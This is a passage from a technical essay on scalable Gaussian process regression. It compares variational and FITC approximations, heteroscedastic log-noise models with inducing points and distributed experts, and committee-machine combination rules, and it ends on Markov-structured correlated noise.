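The first term is DTC's log marginal likelihood. The trace is the sum of the λᵢ. It appears because the bound averages the log likelihood over the variation that the inducing points miss. If f(xᵢ) varies around the sparse curve with variance λᵢ, the expected squared distance to the measurement grows by λᵢ, which lowers the expected Gaussian log likelihood by λᵢ/(2σ²).

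This penalty corrects a serious fault of DTC, which can grossly overestimate the marginal likelihood. Better inducing points reduce the penalty by making the λᵢ smaller, but a larger σ² also reduces it, whether or not the noise is really larger.

If the true noise variance is 0.1, λᵢ is 0.1 at every measurement, and the kernel, the inducing points and the function values at those points are fixed at their true values, then the average squared distance from the measurements to the sparse curve is 0.2. DTC counts all of this as noise and estimates σ² = 0.2. Titsias's bound adds λᵢ again and gives 0.3. FITC subtracts λᵢ and gives the correct value, 0.1.

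FITC succeeds here because λ is the same everywhere and the inducing points can't move. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) calls FITC's predictive distribution more accurate than the variational one because FITC adds the diagonal of K − Q to the noise. That argument is fair for fixed inducing points, but it does not cover cases where the fitting procedure can move them.

Some high noise estimates have a cause other than the bound itself. Bauer and colleagues fitted both methods to 7,168 training points from a simulated robot arm with 32 inputs, using 40 inducing points. For comparison, they trained an exact GP on 2,048 of the training points.

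| Method | Noise standard deviation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP on a subset | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| FITC | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| Variational, random start | 1 | 0.979 |
| Variational, kernel parameters frozen at first | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Variational, started from FITC's solution | 0.213 | 0.212 |

From a random start, the variational method treated nearly all the variation as noise. The optimiser had failed to find the solution in the last row, where the bound was far better. Even at that solution, the noise estimate was somewhat above the exact GP's. FITC predicted the mean just as well with a noise estimate about fifty times smaller, a difference that RMSE doesn't measure.

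### Tighter bounds

Two groups independently published the same improvement in February 2025. Titsias's original method leaves the missed variation at its prior variance λᵢ, although the measurement at that input carries some information about it. The new version allows a smaller variance, and the penalty for each measurement changes from

λᵢ / 2σ² to ½ log(1 + λᵢ/σ²)

The new penalty is never larger than the old one. When λᵢ equals σ², it is 0.35 instead of 0.5, and when λᵢ is ten times σ², it is 1.2 instead of 5. Raising σ² therefore lowers the new penalty by less than it lowered the old one. In the simple case above, the noise estimate drops from 0.30 to 0.27, still far above the true value of 0.10.

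Published results also show that a tighter bound can partly correct the noise estimate. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, fitted a one-dimensional data set with five inducing points. Their tighter bound lowered the estimated noise from 0.126 to 0.115 and raised the kernel variance from 0.087 to 0.107, so f accounted for more of the variation. *Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports shifts in the same direction for approximations that keep whole diagonal blocks.

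Titsias compared the bounds with an exact GP on three data sets of roughly 10,000 training points each. The table gives average negative log predictive densities.

| Method | Inducing points | Pol | Bike | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | none | −1.089 | −3.105 | 0.386 |
| 2009 bound | 1,024 | −0.821 | −2.176 | 0.387 |
| 2025 bound | 1,024 | −0.920 | −2.326 | 0.387 |
| 2009 bound | 2,048 | −0.958 | −2.337 | 0.387 |
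| 2025 bound | 2,048 | −0.998 | −2.511 | 0.387 |

On Pol, switching to the tighter bound closed 37% of the gap to the exact GP, and doubling the inducing points closed 51%. On Bike, each change closed only about a sixth of the gap. The tighter bound requires no extra computation, so there is little reason not to use it, but it is not a substitute for using enough inducing points.

Another approach is to compromise between FITC and the variational method. The review by Liu and colleagues describes a family of objectives with a parameter α. Setting α = 1 gives FITC, and the objective approaches Titsias's 2009 bound as α goes to 0. Intermediate values such as 0.5 often give better predictions than either method. In the simple case above, α = 0.5 gives a noise variance of 0.21.

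### How the predictive variance gets divided

For very large data sets, the usual choice is a version of Titsias's method that processes the data in small batches. Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2019), in *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors*, examined how it splits the predictive variance. Each measurement contributes

log N(yᵢ; μ(xᵢ), σ²) − v(xᵢ) / 2σ²

to the objective, where v is the model variance. For a new measurement, the predictive variance is v + σ², so the two parts count equally. During fitting they do not. The squared residual is divided by σ² alone, so a large residual pushes σ² up but gives no reason to increase v, which appears only as a cost.

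On many of the 12 data sets, which ranged from about 10⁴ to 10⁶ points, the model variance was much smaller than the noise variance σ², so the predictive variance was nearly the same at every input. A variance this uniform gives little information about where the model is more or less certain, even if the model's average density score is respectable.

Jankowiak and colleagues proposed fitting the predictive distribution directly, with

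log N(yᵢ; μ(xᵢ), σ² + v(xᵢ))

for each measurement and an adjustable penalty for departing from the prior. This reversed the split, and v became the dominant part. On density scores, the new method had an average rank of 1.17 among six scalable methods, against 4.33 for the standard one. It also beat exact GPs with constant noise on most data sets, which the researchers attribute at least partly to its ability to represent uneven noise. Exact GPs still had the lowest RMSE on most of them.

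The better scores do not make v a better measure of ignorance. The fit term depends only on the sum σ² + v, so v can absorb noise that more data would not remove. Jankowiak and colleagues call the distinction between σ² and v arbitrary from the point of view of prediction, but allow that some applications may need it. For those applications, the new objective risks counting noise as model variance, which is the opposite of the standard objective's error.

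### Adding inducing points

An artefact of the approximation should disappear as the approximation improves. With the kernel fixed, adding an inducing point never increases any λᵢ. The table shows λ midway between two inducing points when s² = 1.

| Spacing of the inducing points | λ midway between them |
|---|---|
| 4 length-scales | 0.96 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.35 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.03 |
| ½ length-scale | 0.002 |

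The noise variance exp(g) of a log-noise process does not depend on the inducing points for f in this way. A practical test is therefore to refit the model with several times as many inducing points. If the varying part of the variance came from K − Q, it will shrink towards zero and σ² will move towards the exact GP's estimate. If the model has a separate noise process and the data support it, the variation will remain.

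The test can fail with FITC when the optimiser is free to move the inducing points. Bauer and colleagues show that adding a point lowers λ at every input, which can make FITC's objective worse. The optimiser can avoid this by placing the new point exactly on top of an old one, where it has no effect. In one experiment they started with an inducing point at each of 100 measurements, which reproduces the exact GP. Optimising FITC's objective then moved the points away from that solution and clumped them together, improving the negative log marginal likelihood from 33.9 to 28.4. The test therefore needs either inducing points fixed at well-spread positions or Titsias's bound, which an extra inducing point can never make worse.

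Adding only a few inducing points may also give a misleading picture of the noise estimate. Bauer and colleagues drew 1,024 training points from a GP with four inputs and a constant noise variance of 0.01, and varied the number of inducing points from 16 to 1,024. The variational noise estimate began too high and approached the exact GP's. FITC's estimate fell far too low at intermediate numbers before it recovered, so someone who compared only two of the smaller settings could have seen its error grow as inducing points were added.

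With enough well-spread inducing points, FITC becomes an ordinary GP with a single σ², whatever the true noise looks like, so the varying part vanishing is not evidence that the noise is constant. Checking whether the noise varies requires a model with a term for varying noise, or a comparison of residuals in different regions.

With many input variables, it may be impossible to add enough inducing points. The λᵢ measure how close the approximation is, and computing them takes only about nm² operations. On Elevators, the λᵢ were close to zero with 1,024 inducing points, and both the noise estimate and the density score nearly matched the exact GP's. When the λᵢ are as large as the estimated σ², the noise estimate depends heavily on the choice of approximation.

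## The log-noise process with inducing points and with many experts

Adding a second GP for the log noise roughly doubles the computation needed for exact regression, which is already too much for large data sets. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation by giving each process its own inducing points, rewriting the objective so that training can use small batches of data, and dividing the data among experts. They call the sparse version VSHGP, the minibatch version SVSHGP and the distributed version DVSHGP.

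### Separate inducing points for f and g

The sparse version uses m inducing points for f and a separate set of u inducing points for g, at different inputs. If the function varies quickly but its noise varies slowly, as may happen, g needs far fewer points than f. The number of operations falls from about n³ to nm² + nu².

Training maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

log N(y; 0, Q + R) − ½ Σ λᵢ/Rᵢ − ¼ Σ τᵢ² − KL

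As before, Q is the inducing-point approximation to the covariance of f, and λᵢ is the variance of f at input i that the inducing points do not explain. The log-noise process has mean γᵢ and variance τᵢ² at input i, and R is the diagonal matrix with entries Rᵢ = exp(γᵢ − τᵢ²/2).

Most of the bound comes from averaging the log density of each measurement over the uncertainty in f and g. If a measurement misses the sparse curve by r, this average is, up to a constant,

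−½γ − ½(r² + λ) exp(−γ + τ²/2)

because the average of exp(−g) is exp(−γ + τ²/2). That factor equals 1/R, and γ equals log R + τ²/2, so the expression becomes

−½ log R − r²/2R − λ/2R − ¼τ²

The first two pieces are the log density of a Gaussian with noise variance R. Combined over all the measurements and all possible sparse curves, they give the first term of the bound, which rewards a good fit and penalizes flexibility. The piece with λ is Titsias's penalty for inducing points that miss part of f, with R in place of σ². The piece with τ² penalizes uncertainty about g, including any part of g that its own inducing points miss. The KL term, now for g at its inducing points, discourages changes in the noise that the data don't support. If the inducing points miss nothing, the bound equals that of Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias.

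As in their method, the half-variance has a plus sign in prediction, so the predicted noise variance is exp(τ²) times the value used in training. Sparse approximation can make this gap large. If g has a prior variance of 2, then far from all its inducing points, training uses 0.37 times the median noise variance and prediction uses 2.7 times.

The λ penalty can also distort the noise estimate. In the previous section's example, with constant σ² and λ = 0.1 everywhere, the estimate was 0.3 instead of 0.1. With a log-noise process, the same error can affect only some regions. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.1 throughout, and the inducing points capture f perfectly in one region but leave λ = 0.1 in another. If g can differ freely between the regions and its own uncertainty is negligible, the best estimates are 0.1 in the first region and 0.3 in the second. Training then gives measurements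 in the second region a third of their proper weight, so f follows them less closely, and the larger residuals raise the noise estimate further.

### One number per measurement

The Gaussian distribution of g at its u inducing points has u means and u(u + 1)/2 variances and covariances. For 175 inducing points, that makes 15,575 numbers to optimise. As in the method of Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias, the best solution depends on only one number per measurement, here called Λᵢ, which is never negative. With k_g as the kernel of g and μ₀ as its prior mean, the mean of g at an inducing point z is

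μ₀ + Σ k_g(z, xᵢ)(Λᵢ − ½)

If f were known exactly, the best Λᵢ would be rᵢ²/(2Rᵢ). A measurement whose squared residual equals Rᵢ then has Λᵢ = ½ and leaves the mean of g unchanged. A squared residual four times as large gives Λᵢ = 2 and raises the mean by 1.5 times the kernel value, while a residual of zero lowers it by only half the kernel value. This is the asymmetry between large and small residuals described earlier.

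An expert with 350 measurements and 175 inducing points, a size that Liu and colleagues used, therefore needs 350 Λ values instead of 15,575 means and covariances. The saving disappears when u is below about √(2n), or 265 for 35,000 measurements, because there are then fewer means and covariances than Λ values.

The optimiser starts with every Λᵢ at ½, which sets g to its prior mean. Other starting values would push g far from that mean in large data sets, because the sum has n terms. The optimiser first adjusts only the Λᵢ values, to estimate the noise roughly, and then adjusts all parameters together.

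### Training in small batches

Every evaluation of this bound still uses all n measurements. The minibatch version treats the distribution of f at its inducing points as another free Gaussian, instead of solving for the best one. The bound then contains a separate term for each measurement,

log N(yᵢ; mᵢ, Rᵢ) − vᵢ/2Rᵢ − ¼τᵢ²

and subtracts one KL term for f and one for g. Here mᵢ and vᵢ are the current posterior mean and variance of f. The sum over a random batch of b measurements, multiplied by n/b, is an unbiased estimate of the sum over all the data. One step takes about bm² + bu² + m³ + u³ operations, however large the data set is. In the largest test, with two million measurements, batches of 5,000 and 2,500 inducing points per process, a step takes about 270 times fewer operations than one evaluation of the sparse version's bound would.

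But the optimiser has more parameters to fit, because the shortcut through Λ no longer applies. In that test, the two Gaussians have 6.3 million free entries. Liu and colleagues update these with natural gradients, which scale each step by how much it changes the distribution, and use the standard optimiser Adam for the other parameters. On a small example, this converged faster than Adam alone, and both approached the sparse version's solution.

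The model variance vᵢ appears in this objective only as a penalty, as it does in the constant-noise objective that Jankowiak and colleagues criticised. A large residual favours raising g nearby, but not v. The fit therefore tends to attribute unexplained variation to noise.

Saul and colleagues had already derived a bound of this form in 2016, for any model in which two latent functions, f and g, set the distribution of each measurement. For Gaussian noise, the averages have closed forms. For other distributions, such as counts with rate exp(f) + exp(g), the method requires a two-dimensional integral for each measurement. In their chained GPs, f and g have different kernels but share inducing inputs, so a slowly varying noise level gets as many inducing points as the function itself.

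### Many experts with one prior

When a fixed set of inducing points serves the whole data set, each point represents more measurements as the data set grows. With 2,500 inducing points for two million measurements, each represents 800 on average. The distributed version splits the data into M parts and trains a sparse two-process model on each, maximising the sum of the models' bounds.

The experts share the prior mean μ₀ and the kernel parameters of f and g, but each has its own inducing points and Λ values. Sharing keeps an expert from overfitting its few hundred measurements. It also gives all the experts the same prior, which the rule for combining them requires.

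Liu and colleagues split the data by k-means clustering, which groups nearby inputs. In their illustration, five experts divide 500 measurements over an interval of length 20, and each expert has ten inducing points per process. A clustered expert covers about 4 units, with one inducing point every 0.4 units. An expert with a random fifth of the data covers the whole interval, with one inducing point every 2 units, although the noise rises and falls with a period of 3.1. With random subsets, the method failed to capture the changing noise.

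To predict at a new input z, a committee machine multiplies the experts' posterior densities. Each posterior already includes the prior, so a product of M posteriors counts the prior M times. The Bayesian committee machine (BCM), which Tresp introduced in 2000, divides out the M − 1 extra copies. The robust version (RBCM), proposed by Deisenroth and Ng in 2015, also gives each expert a weight

wᵢ = ½ (log s² − log vᵢ)

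where s² is the prior variance and vᵢ the expert's posterior variance at z. An expert with a single measurement, as in the first worked example, has a weight of 1.2 at the measured input, 0.2 one length-scale away and 0.01 at two length-scales. The combined variance v follows from

1/v = Σ wᵢ/vᵢ + (1 − Σ wᵢ)/s²

and, if the prior mean is zero, the combined mean is v Σ wᵢμᵢ/vᵢ. Far from all data, every weight goes to zero and v returns to s². A plain product of experts, with no correction for the prior, would give s²/100 there if it had 100 experts, none of which had any relevant data.

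### Why f and g must be combined separately

The distributed version applies this rule to f and g separately, then computes the predictive variance. Combining the experts' predictions for a new measurement, noise included, would be simpler but would wrongly reduce the noise variance. A committee machine treats each expert as an independent source of information, so adding experts reduces the combined variance. That is correct for uncertainty about f, which shrinks with more data, but not for the noise.

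Suppose that f has a prior variance of 1 and that each expert has one measurement at z with a known noise variance of 0.1. Each expert's model variance is then 0.09 and its predictive variance is 0.19. The table gives the predictive variance after combining the experts with the robust weights.

| Experts | Exact answer | Combine f, then add noise | Combine finished predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
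| 1 | 0.191 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.003 |

With 100 experts, the intervals from combining finished predictions would contain only about a quarter of new measurements instead of 95%, even if the mean were exactly right. The first row also shows a smaller defect of the robust weights, which change the answer even when there is only one expert, because its weight is not exactly 1. The original BCM, which sets every weight to 1, gives the exact answer in all three rows when applied to f.

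The same reasoning applies to g. Suppose g has a prior mean of log 0.1 and a prior variance of 4, and each expert arrives at the same mean with a variance of 1. The expected noise variance is then 0.165 for each expert alone. Combining g across ten experts reduces the variance of g to 0.18 and the expected noise variance to 0.110, so the expected noise variance approaches 0.1 rather than zero. Liu and colleagues also favor separate combination because the finished predictions are mixtures of Gaussians, while the rule assumes Gaussians.

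Liu, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that combining experts' finished predictions with the product of experts, the BCM or the RBCM gives a variance that shrinks to zero as the number of experts and the size of their subsets both grow without limit. This holds for both clustered and random subsets. They tested these rules on electricity data with 1.8 million training points and 2,880 subsets. They proposed GRBCM to remedy the shrinking variance.

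| Rule | SMSE | MSLL |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 0.1632 | 1040.3 |
| BCM | 0.0073 | 51.1 |
| RBCM | 0.0027 | 85.7 |
| GRBCM | 0.0024 | −1.3 |

An MSLL of 85.7 means the RBCM did far worse than always predicting the average, although its mean predictions were very accurate. In a later benchmark on two million points of the electricity data, the RBCM had nearly the same SMSE, 0.0023, but an MSLL of −3.06. The two tests split the data differently, but we would expect such a large change from combining f, as Deisenroth and Ng's original rule does, and adding the noise afterwards.

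Despite its theoretical guarantee, GRBCM's MSLL was 1.7 worse than it would have been with a single well-chosen variance. The best possible MSLL for a Gaussian prediction with the same variance everywhere is about ½ log SMSE, or −3.0 for an SMSE of 0.0024.

### Experts that repeat each other

Combining f and g separately keeps the noise from vanishing, but the BCM's formula is still exact only if the experts' data are independent given f(z). This condition held in the example above, where every measurement was at z, but it is usually false when the measurements are elsewhere.

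Suppose that z lies in a gap and that 100 experts each hold one practically noise-free measurement, all at nearly the same input one length-scale away. Together, the measurements carry the same information about f(z) as one of them alone, so the exact variance is 0.63, but the RBCM gives 0.07. If every measurement equals 1, the exact posterior mean at z is 0.61, while the RBCM's combined mean is 1.53.

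Bachoc, Durrande and colleagues (2017), in *Some properties of nested Kriging predictors*, proved that this kind of failure can persist with unlimited noise-free data. For some arrangements of measurements that eventually fill the input space, the prediction error of rules that use only the experts' variances does not go to zero. Where measurements are sparser than average, these rules give distant experts too much total weight because they ignore the correlations between experts. The proof covers the Matérn kernels but not the squared exponential kernel that Liu and colleagues used. The example with 100 experts uses the squared exponential kernel, however, and shows that the problem can still occur there with finite data.

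One remedy is to include those correlations. *Nested Kriging predictions for datasets with large number of observations* (2016) treats the experts' predictions as random variables whose covariances follow from the kernel, and finds their best linear combination. In the example, the 100 experts would count as one. Bachoc and colleagues proved that this method is consistent, meaning its error goes to zero as measurements fill the input space. They also showed that its variance always lies between that of the exact GP and that of the best single expert. However, it must solve an M-by-M system at every new input. Bachoc and colleagues consider it practical for a million measurements, but in a test with many inputs to predict, Liu and colleagues could not run it on more than 50,000 in the GRBCM paper.

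GRBCM needs less computation. One expert, the communication expert, gets a random sample of the whole data set, and every other expert adds that sample to its own data. The rule then weights each expert by how much its own data reduce the variance below that of the communication expert, and corrects for repeated use of the shared sample rather than of the prior. If the sample already contained a measurement at the crowded input in the example, the other experts would add nothing and get almost no weight. Liu and colleagues did not use GRBCM in their distributed two-process model, objecting that it needs Gaussian predictions and an extra global expert. Combining f and g separately would meet the first objection, since each is Gaussian. The second is more serious because an expert with a random sample is poorly suited to learning local noise.

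A generalised product of experts (gPoE) with weights that add up to 1 avoids overconfidence but is underconfident instead. In the example with one measurement per expert at z, its model variance stays at 0.09 however many experts there are, although the exact value with 100 is 0.001. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (Ong, Barucca and colleagues, 2026) reduces each expert's variance before combining the experts. It computes the reduction from the information that data provide about f, which grows more and more slowly as data accumulate. Over four artificial functions and six regression data sets, this lowered the negative log-likelihood by 2.3% and the gap between predicted and observed error sizes by 12.0% on average.

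### Choosing the smoothness from divided data

In *An asymptotic analysis of distributed nonparametric methods*, Szabó and van Zanten (2017) studied an idealised problem in which several machines observe the same signal, each with independent noise. The simplest distributed method averages the machines' posteriors. Averaging reduces the spread but not the bias that each posterior gets from its prior. For example, if 100 experts each have one measurement at z and the true value f(z) is 1, their posterior means average about 0.91. The standard deviation of the averaged posterior is 0.03, so the truth lies three standard deviations away. Szabó and van Zanten proved that for some signals the coverage of the averaged posterior's credible intervals tends to zero. The BCM removes this particular bias by dividing out the extra copies of the prior.

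They found it harder to choose the smoothness, since the methods that worked in their theory required the signal's smoothness to be known. When they instead estimated it with a distributed version of the marginal likelihood, using simulated data divided among 40 machines, the fitted curve was too smooth and its intervals were too narrow. The same procedure gave a better result on the pooled data. Liu and colleagues also choose their shared kernel parameters by summing objectives from separate experts, so a similar error is possible, though clustered experts are trained on different parts of f rather than on the same signal.

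*Optimal recovery and uncertainty quantification for distributed Gaussian process regression* (2022) gives conditions under which combined intervals, slightly widened, cover the true function. The prior must not be too smooth, and the number of machines must not grow too quickly. For N measurements of a function with smoothness β and d inputs, one result requires the number of machines to grow more slowly than N to the power (2β − 3d)/(4β). With 11 inputs, as in the electricity data, the result allows no growth unless β is above 16.5. This condition may not be necessary, but such theory offers little assurance for thousands of experts in many dimensions.

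### The benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared their methods with others on one artificial data set and four real ones. The table gives the number of inducing points per process in the minibatch version and the total over all experts in the distributed version.

| Data | Inputs | Training points | Minibatch | Distributed | Best SMSE | Best MSLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 10,000 | 300 | 5,000 | Five methods close | Distributed and minibatch |
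| Protein structure | 9 | 35,000 | 400 | 17,500 | Distributed PIC | Distributed |
| Robot arm (sarcos) | 21 | 40,000 | 600 | 21,000 | Near-tie | Near-tie |
| Road elevation (3droad) | 3 | 390,000 | 500 | 200,000 | Distributed | Distributed |
| Electricity | 11 | 2,000,000 | 2,500 | 600,000 | Distributed | Distributed |

The distributed version had far more inducing points in every test. Its advantage shows that dividing the data makes it practical to use that many points, but not that local experts are better for a given number of points. Each electricity expert had 1,000 measurements and 300 inducing points per process, so one pass through all the experts takes about one-seventieth of the computation needed for a pass with 2,500 global points.

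The full figures for the electricity data are averages over five runs. The last column, computed from the SMSE as above, gives the best MSLL that a single variance could achieve with the same errors.

| Method | SMSE | MSLL | Hours | Best MSLL with one variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed two-process | 0.0020 | −3.45 | 11.1 | −3.11 |
| Minibatch two-process | 0.0029 | −3.12 | 7.4 | −2.92 |
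| RBCM, constant noise | 0.0023 | −3.06 | 4.0 | −3.04 |
| Minibatch GP, constant noise | 0.0028 | −2.85 | 3.6 | −2.94 |
| Two GPs on a subset | 0.0103 | −1.95 | 4.7 | −2.29 |
| Distributed PIC | 0.0042 | none | 47.2 | −2.74 |

The distributed and minibatch two-process models beat their single-variance limits by 0.34 and 0.20 respectively, so their changing variances contained information about where errors would be large. The constant-noise methods were close to the limit or worse. Adding the noise process improved the MSLL by 0.38 for the experts and 0.27 for the minibatch method, but multiplied the computing time by 2.8 and 2.1. These times are only a rough guide to efficiency because the minibatch methods used software that runs well on parallel hardware. Liu and colleagues also suspect that unoptimised code explains the time for distributed PIC, a method whose noise can be correlated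 between measurements.

The global version predicted the mean less accurately. On the electricity data, its SMSE was slightly worse than the constant-noise minibatch GP's. On the road data, Liu and colleagues report that both the minibatch version and GPz, another model with a log-noise process, lost accuracy in the mean because they estimated the noise poorly. Their MSLL was only about as good as a constant-noise sparse GP's. With too few inducing points, f misses local detail, g rises to account for the residuals, and the model gives those measurements less weight. The distributed version followed the roads more closely, and its noise estimates varied less from place to place. Some of the variation that the global methods modeled as noise was therefore probably signal.

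Liu and colleagues retrained the distributed model on the robot-arm data, where it had only tied with the constant-noise RBCM, using just five inducing points per expert for g. Training took about 350 seconds, and the model reached an SMSE of 0.0099 and an MSLL of −2.303. The single-variance limit for that SMSE is −2.308, so the varying noise estimate neither helped nor hurt here.

These scores test the predictive variance as a whole. Where data are plentiful, most of that variance is noise, so an error in the model variance barely affects the score. If the noise variance is 0.1, replacing a correct model variance of 0.009 with 0.001 changes the total by 7%. The benchmark therefore can't rule out the overconfidence about f that redundant experts cause.

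### Whether divided experts recover the noise

In simulated data the true f and g are known, so a test can check each separately. Wang and Chen (2019), in *Distributed Variational Inference-Based Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Metamodeling*, did this with the one-dimensional function that Liu and colleagues used as an illustration. They trained a two-process model without inducing points on each subset of the data, then combined the subsets' predictions separately for f and for g. The table shows their results for 10,000 measurements in ten subsets, averaged over 25 repetitions. Coverage is the share of inputs at which a nominal 95% interval contains the true value of f or g.

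| Rule | Subsets | Error in g (RMSE) | Coverage of f | Coverage of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided model | none | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| RBCM | clusters | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| RBCM | random | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| GRBCM | clusters and a shared sample | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| gPoE | clusters | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| gPoE | clusters and a shared sample | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.3 |

Dividing the data hardly affected the error in f but made the estimate of g much worse. An error of 1.21 in g corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in the noise variance, compared with a factor of 1.13 for the undivided model. Every distributed method was also badly overconfident about g, and most had lower coverage as the amount of data grew. The undivided model's coverage of g also fell, from 0.93 with 500 measurements to 0.86 with 10,000.

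The clustered RBCM in this table uses the same combination rule as the distributed model of Liu and colleagues. However, Wang and Chen fitted the kernel parameters separately in each subset, including those of g and its prior mean, which a single subset determines poorly. Liu and colleagues shared them across subsets, which should make g more stable, but they did not report coverage.

GRBCM's coverage of f is surprisingly low for a method designed to give consistent variances. Part of the reason may be that the formula Wang and Chen print for the combined mean of f leaves out the communication expert's mean, although the general GRBCM formula includes it and their variance formula includes that expert's variance. The shared sample halved the error in g for both GRBCM and the generalised product.

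The number of experts also matters. Wang and Chen found that accuracy and coverage generally worsened with ten subsets instead of five. On the protein data, Liu and colleagues likewise got better results from fewer, larger experts with more inducing points. Extra experts make training faster. Eight processor cores cut the distributed version's training time by a factor of about 3.5. But with more experts, each has less data to separate noise from signal.

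### Later versions

Liu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Modulating Scalable Gaussian Processes for Expressive Statistical Learning*, replaced g with a latent function w that scales the signal and the noise together:

y = exp(w(x)) f(x) + ε, where ε has variance c exp(2w(x))

This model allows the function's amplitude to vary between regions, which the original does not. But if the amplitude doubles, the noise variance must quadruple. The model therefore suits instruments whose error is proportional to the signal, and is a poor choice where the noise rises while the signal's amplitude stays the same.

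The older rules for combining experts are still in use despite the proofs against them. *Refined climatologies of future precipitation over High Mountain Asia* (2025) uses the RBCM to apply GPs to large data sets, with shared kernel parameters to prevent overfitting. *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025) updates a set of experts as data arrive, selects a limited number of them for each prediction, and can combine those by product or committee-machine rules. Limiting the number of experts limits how often the rule can count the same information, but it does not make the selected experts independent.

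Two recent methods for uneven noise use Vecchia's neighbour approximation instead of inducing points or experts. Patil and colleagues keep the second GP and sample it, while Potter and colleagues smooth the residuals instead, which keeps computation nearly proportional to n. Potter and colleagues say the literature lacks a scalable method that handles uneven noise without needing repeated inputs, but the methods of Liu and colleagues had already met all three conditions. The smoothers Potter and colleagues use cover one and two input variables, so they could not be applied unchanged to the protein or electricity data, which have nine and eleven.

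## Correlated noise with a Markov structure

A log-noise process lets the size of the measurement errors vary, but the errors are still independent of each other once g is known. Many real errors are correlated, meaning that the error in one measurement helps predict the error in another. For example, a thermometer that has drifted reads too high all afternoon, and a storm delays hundreds of flights on the same day. Correlated noise may still have the same variance everywhere.

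### Errors that measurements share

A model of correlated noise adds a second GP to f itself, instead of placing one on the logarithm of the noise variance:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + ε(xᵢ)

Here the noise ε has mean zero and its own kernel. The noise covariance matrix S replaces N in the formulas for the posterior. If the noise is uncorrelated and only its variance varies between data points, S is diagonal with unequal entries. Correlated noise also gives S nonzero entries off the diagonal.

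Those numbers limit what repeated measurements can achieve. The earlier example had repeated measurements at one input, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Measurements | Model variance, independent errors | Model variance, errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.048 |

With a correlation of 0.5, half of the noise variance comes from an error that all the measurements share, and averaging can't remove it. Treating the hundred errors as independent would make the stated model variance 48 times too small.

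The data alone don't determine which part of the variation is f and which is ε. The measurements have covariance K + S, so exchanging the two kernels leaves the likelihood unchanged. Repeated measurements can separate a wiggly function from independent noise, but not from an error that depends on x, because that error repeats along with the function. The user needs other information, such as knowing that the errors depend on the time of measurement rather than on x.

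Correlated noise also requires more computation. The sparse methods described so far are fast partly because N is diagonal and trivial to invert. Inverting a full matrix S requires the n³ operations that inducing points were meant to avoid.

### Zeros in the inverse covariance

*A Distributed Variational Inference Framework for Unifying Parallel Sparse Gaussian Process Regression* (Hoang, Hoang and Low, 2016) recovers the speed by restricting which errors can be directly linked. It divides the data into numbered blocks and gives the noise a Markov property of order B. If the numbers of two blocks differ by more than B, the errors in one are independent of those in the other, given the errors in all remaining blocks. With B = 1, each block is directly linked only to the blocks just before and after it. Errors in distant blocks can still be correlated, but only through the blocks in between.

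For Gaussian errors with covariance S, two errors εᵢ and εⱼ are independent given the others when the entry (S⁻¹)ᵢⱼ is zero. The log density of the errors is −½ εᵀS⁻¹ε plus a constant, so the coefficient of the product εᵢεⱼ is −(S⁻¹)ᵢⱼ. If it is zero, no term contains both errors, and their joint density factors once the others are fixed.

Three equally spaced points are enough to show this. Let the correlation be 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two end points.

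| | Row of S | Row of S⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.33, −0.67, 0 |
| Point 2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | −0.67, 1.67, −0.67 |
| Point 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0, −0.67, 1.33 |

The corner of the inverse is zero because the end points' correlation, 0.25, is 0.5 × 0.5, the correlation that passes through the middle point. If the end points were uncorrelated instead, the corner of the inverse would be 0.5, and the end points would have a correlation of −0.33 given the middle point.

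With blocks of points instead of single points, S⁻¹ is block-banded, meaning all its non-zero blocks lie within B places of the diagonal. For 2,000 blocks of points and B = 1, that leaves 5,998 of the matrix's 4 million blocks to compute, although S itself has no zeros.

Few kernels have the Markov property exactly. Hoang and colleagues use a squared exponential kernel. If three equally spaced points have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, this kernel gives the two end points a correlation of only 0.06. The construction keeps the covariances between blocks up to B places apart and replaces the others with those implied by the blocks in between. In this example, the end points get a correlation of 0.25, which is four times too high. *Parallel Gaussian Process Regression for Big Data* (Low, Yu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the construction and proved that no other matrix with a block-banded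 inverse is closer to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Dividing the work among machines

Hoang and colleagues generalise Titsias's 2009 bound to any noise covariance S:

log p(y) ≥ log N(y; 0, Q + S) − ½ trace(S⁻¹(K − Q))

When S = σ²I, this is the original bound. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of S⁻¹ and K − Q, so computing it requires only the entries of K − Q inside the band.

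The band also allows the computation to be split. In the three-point case, the joint density of the errors is the density of ε₁ given ε₂, times that of ε₂ given ε₃, times that of ε₃. Written out,

εᵀS⁻¹ε = (ε₁ − 0.5ε₂)²/0.75 + (ε₂ − 0.5ε₃)²/0.75 + ε₃²

Each term involves only one point and the next, so none involves both ε₁ and ε₃. In general, S⁻¹ is a sum of pieces Pₖ, one for each block k. A machine needs only block k and the B blocks that follow to compute Pₖ. It calculates how strongly the errors in those B blocks predict the errors in block k, and how much variance remains.

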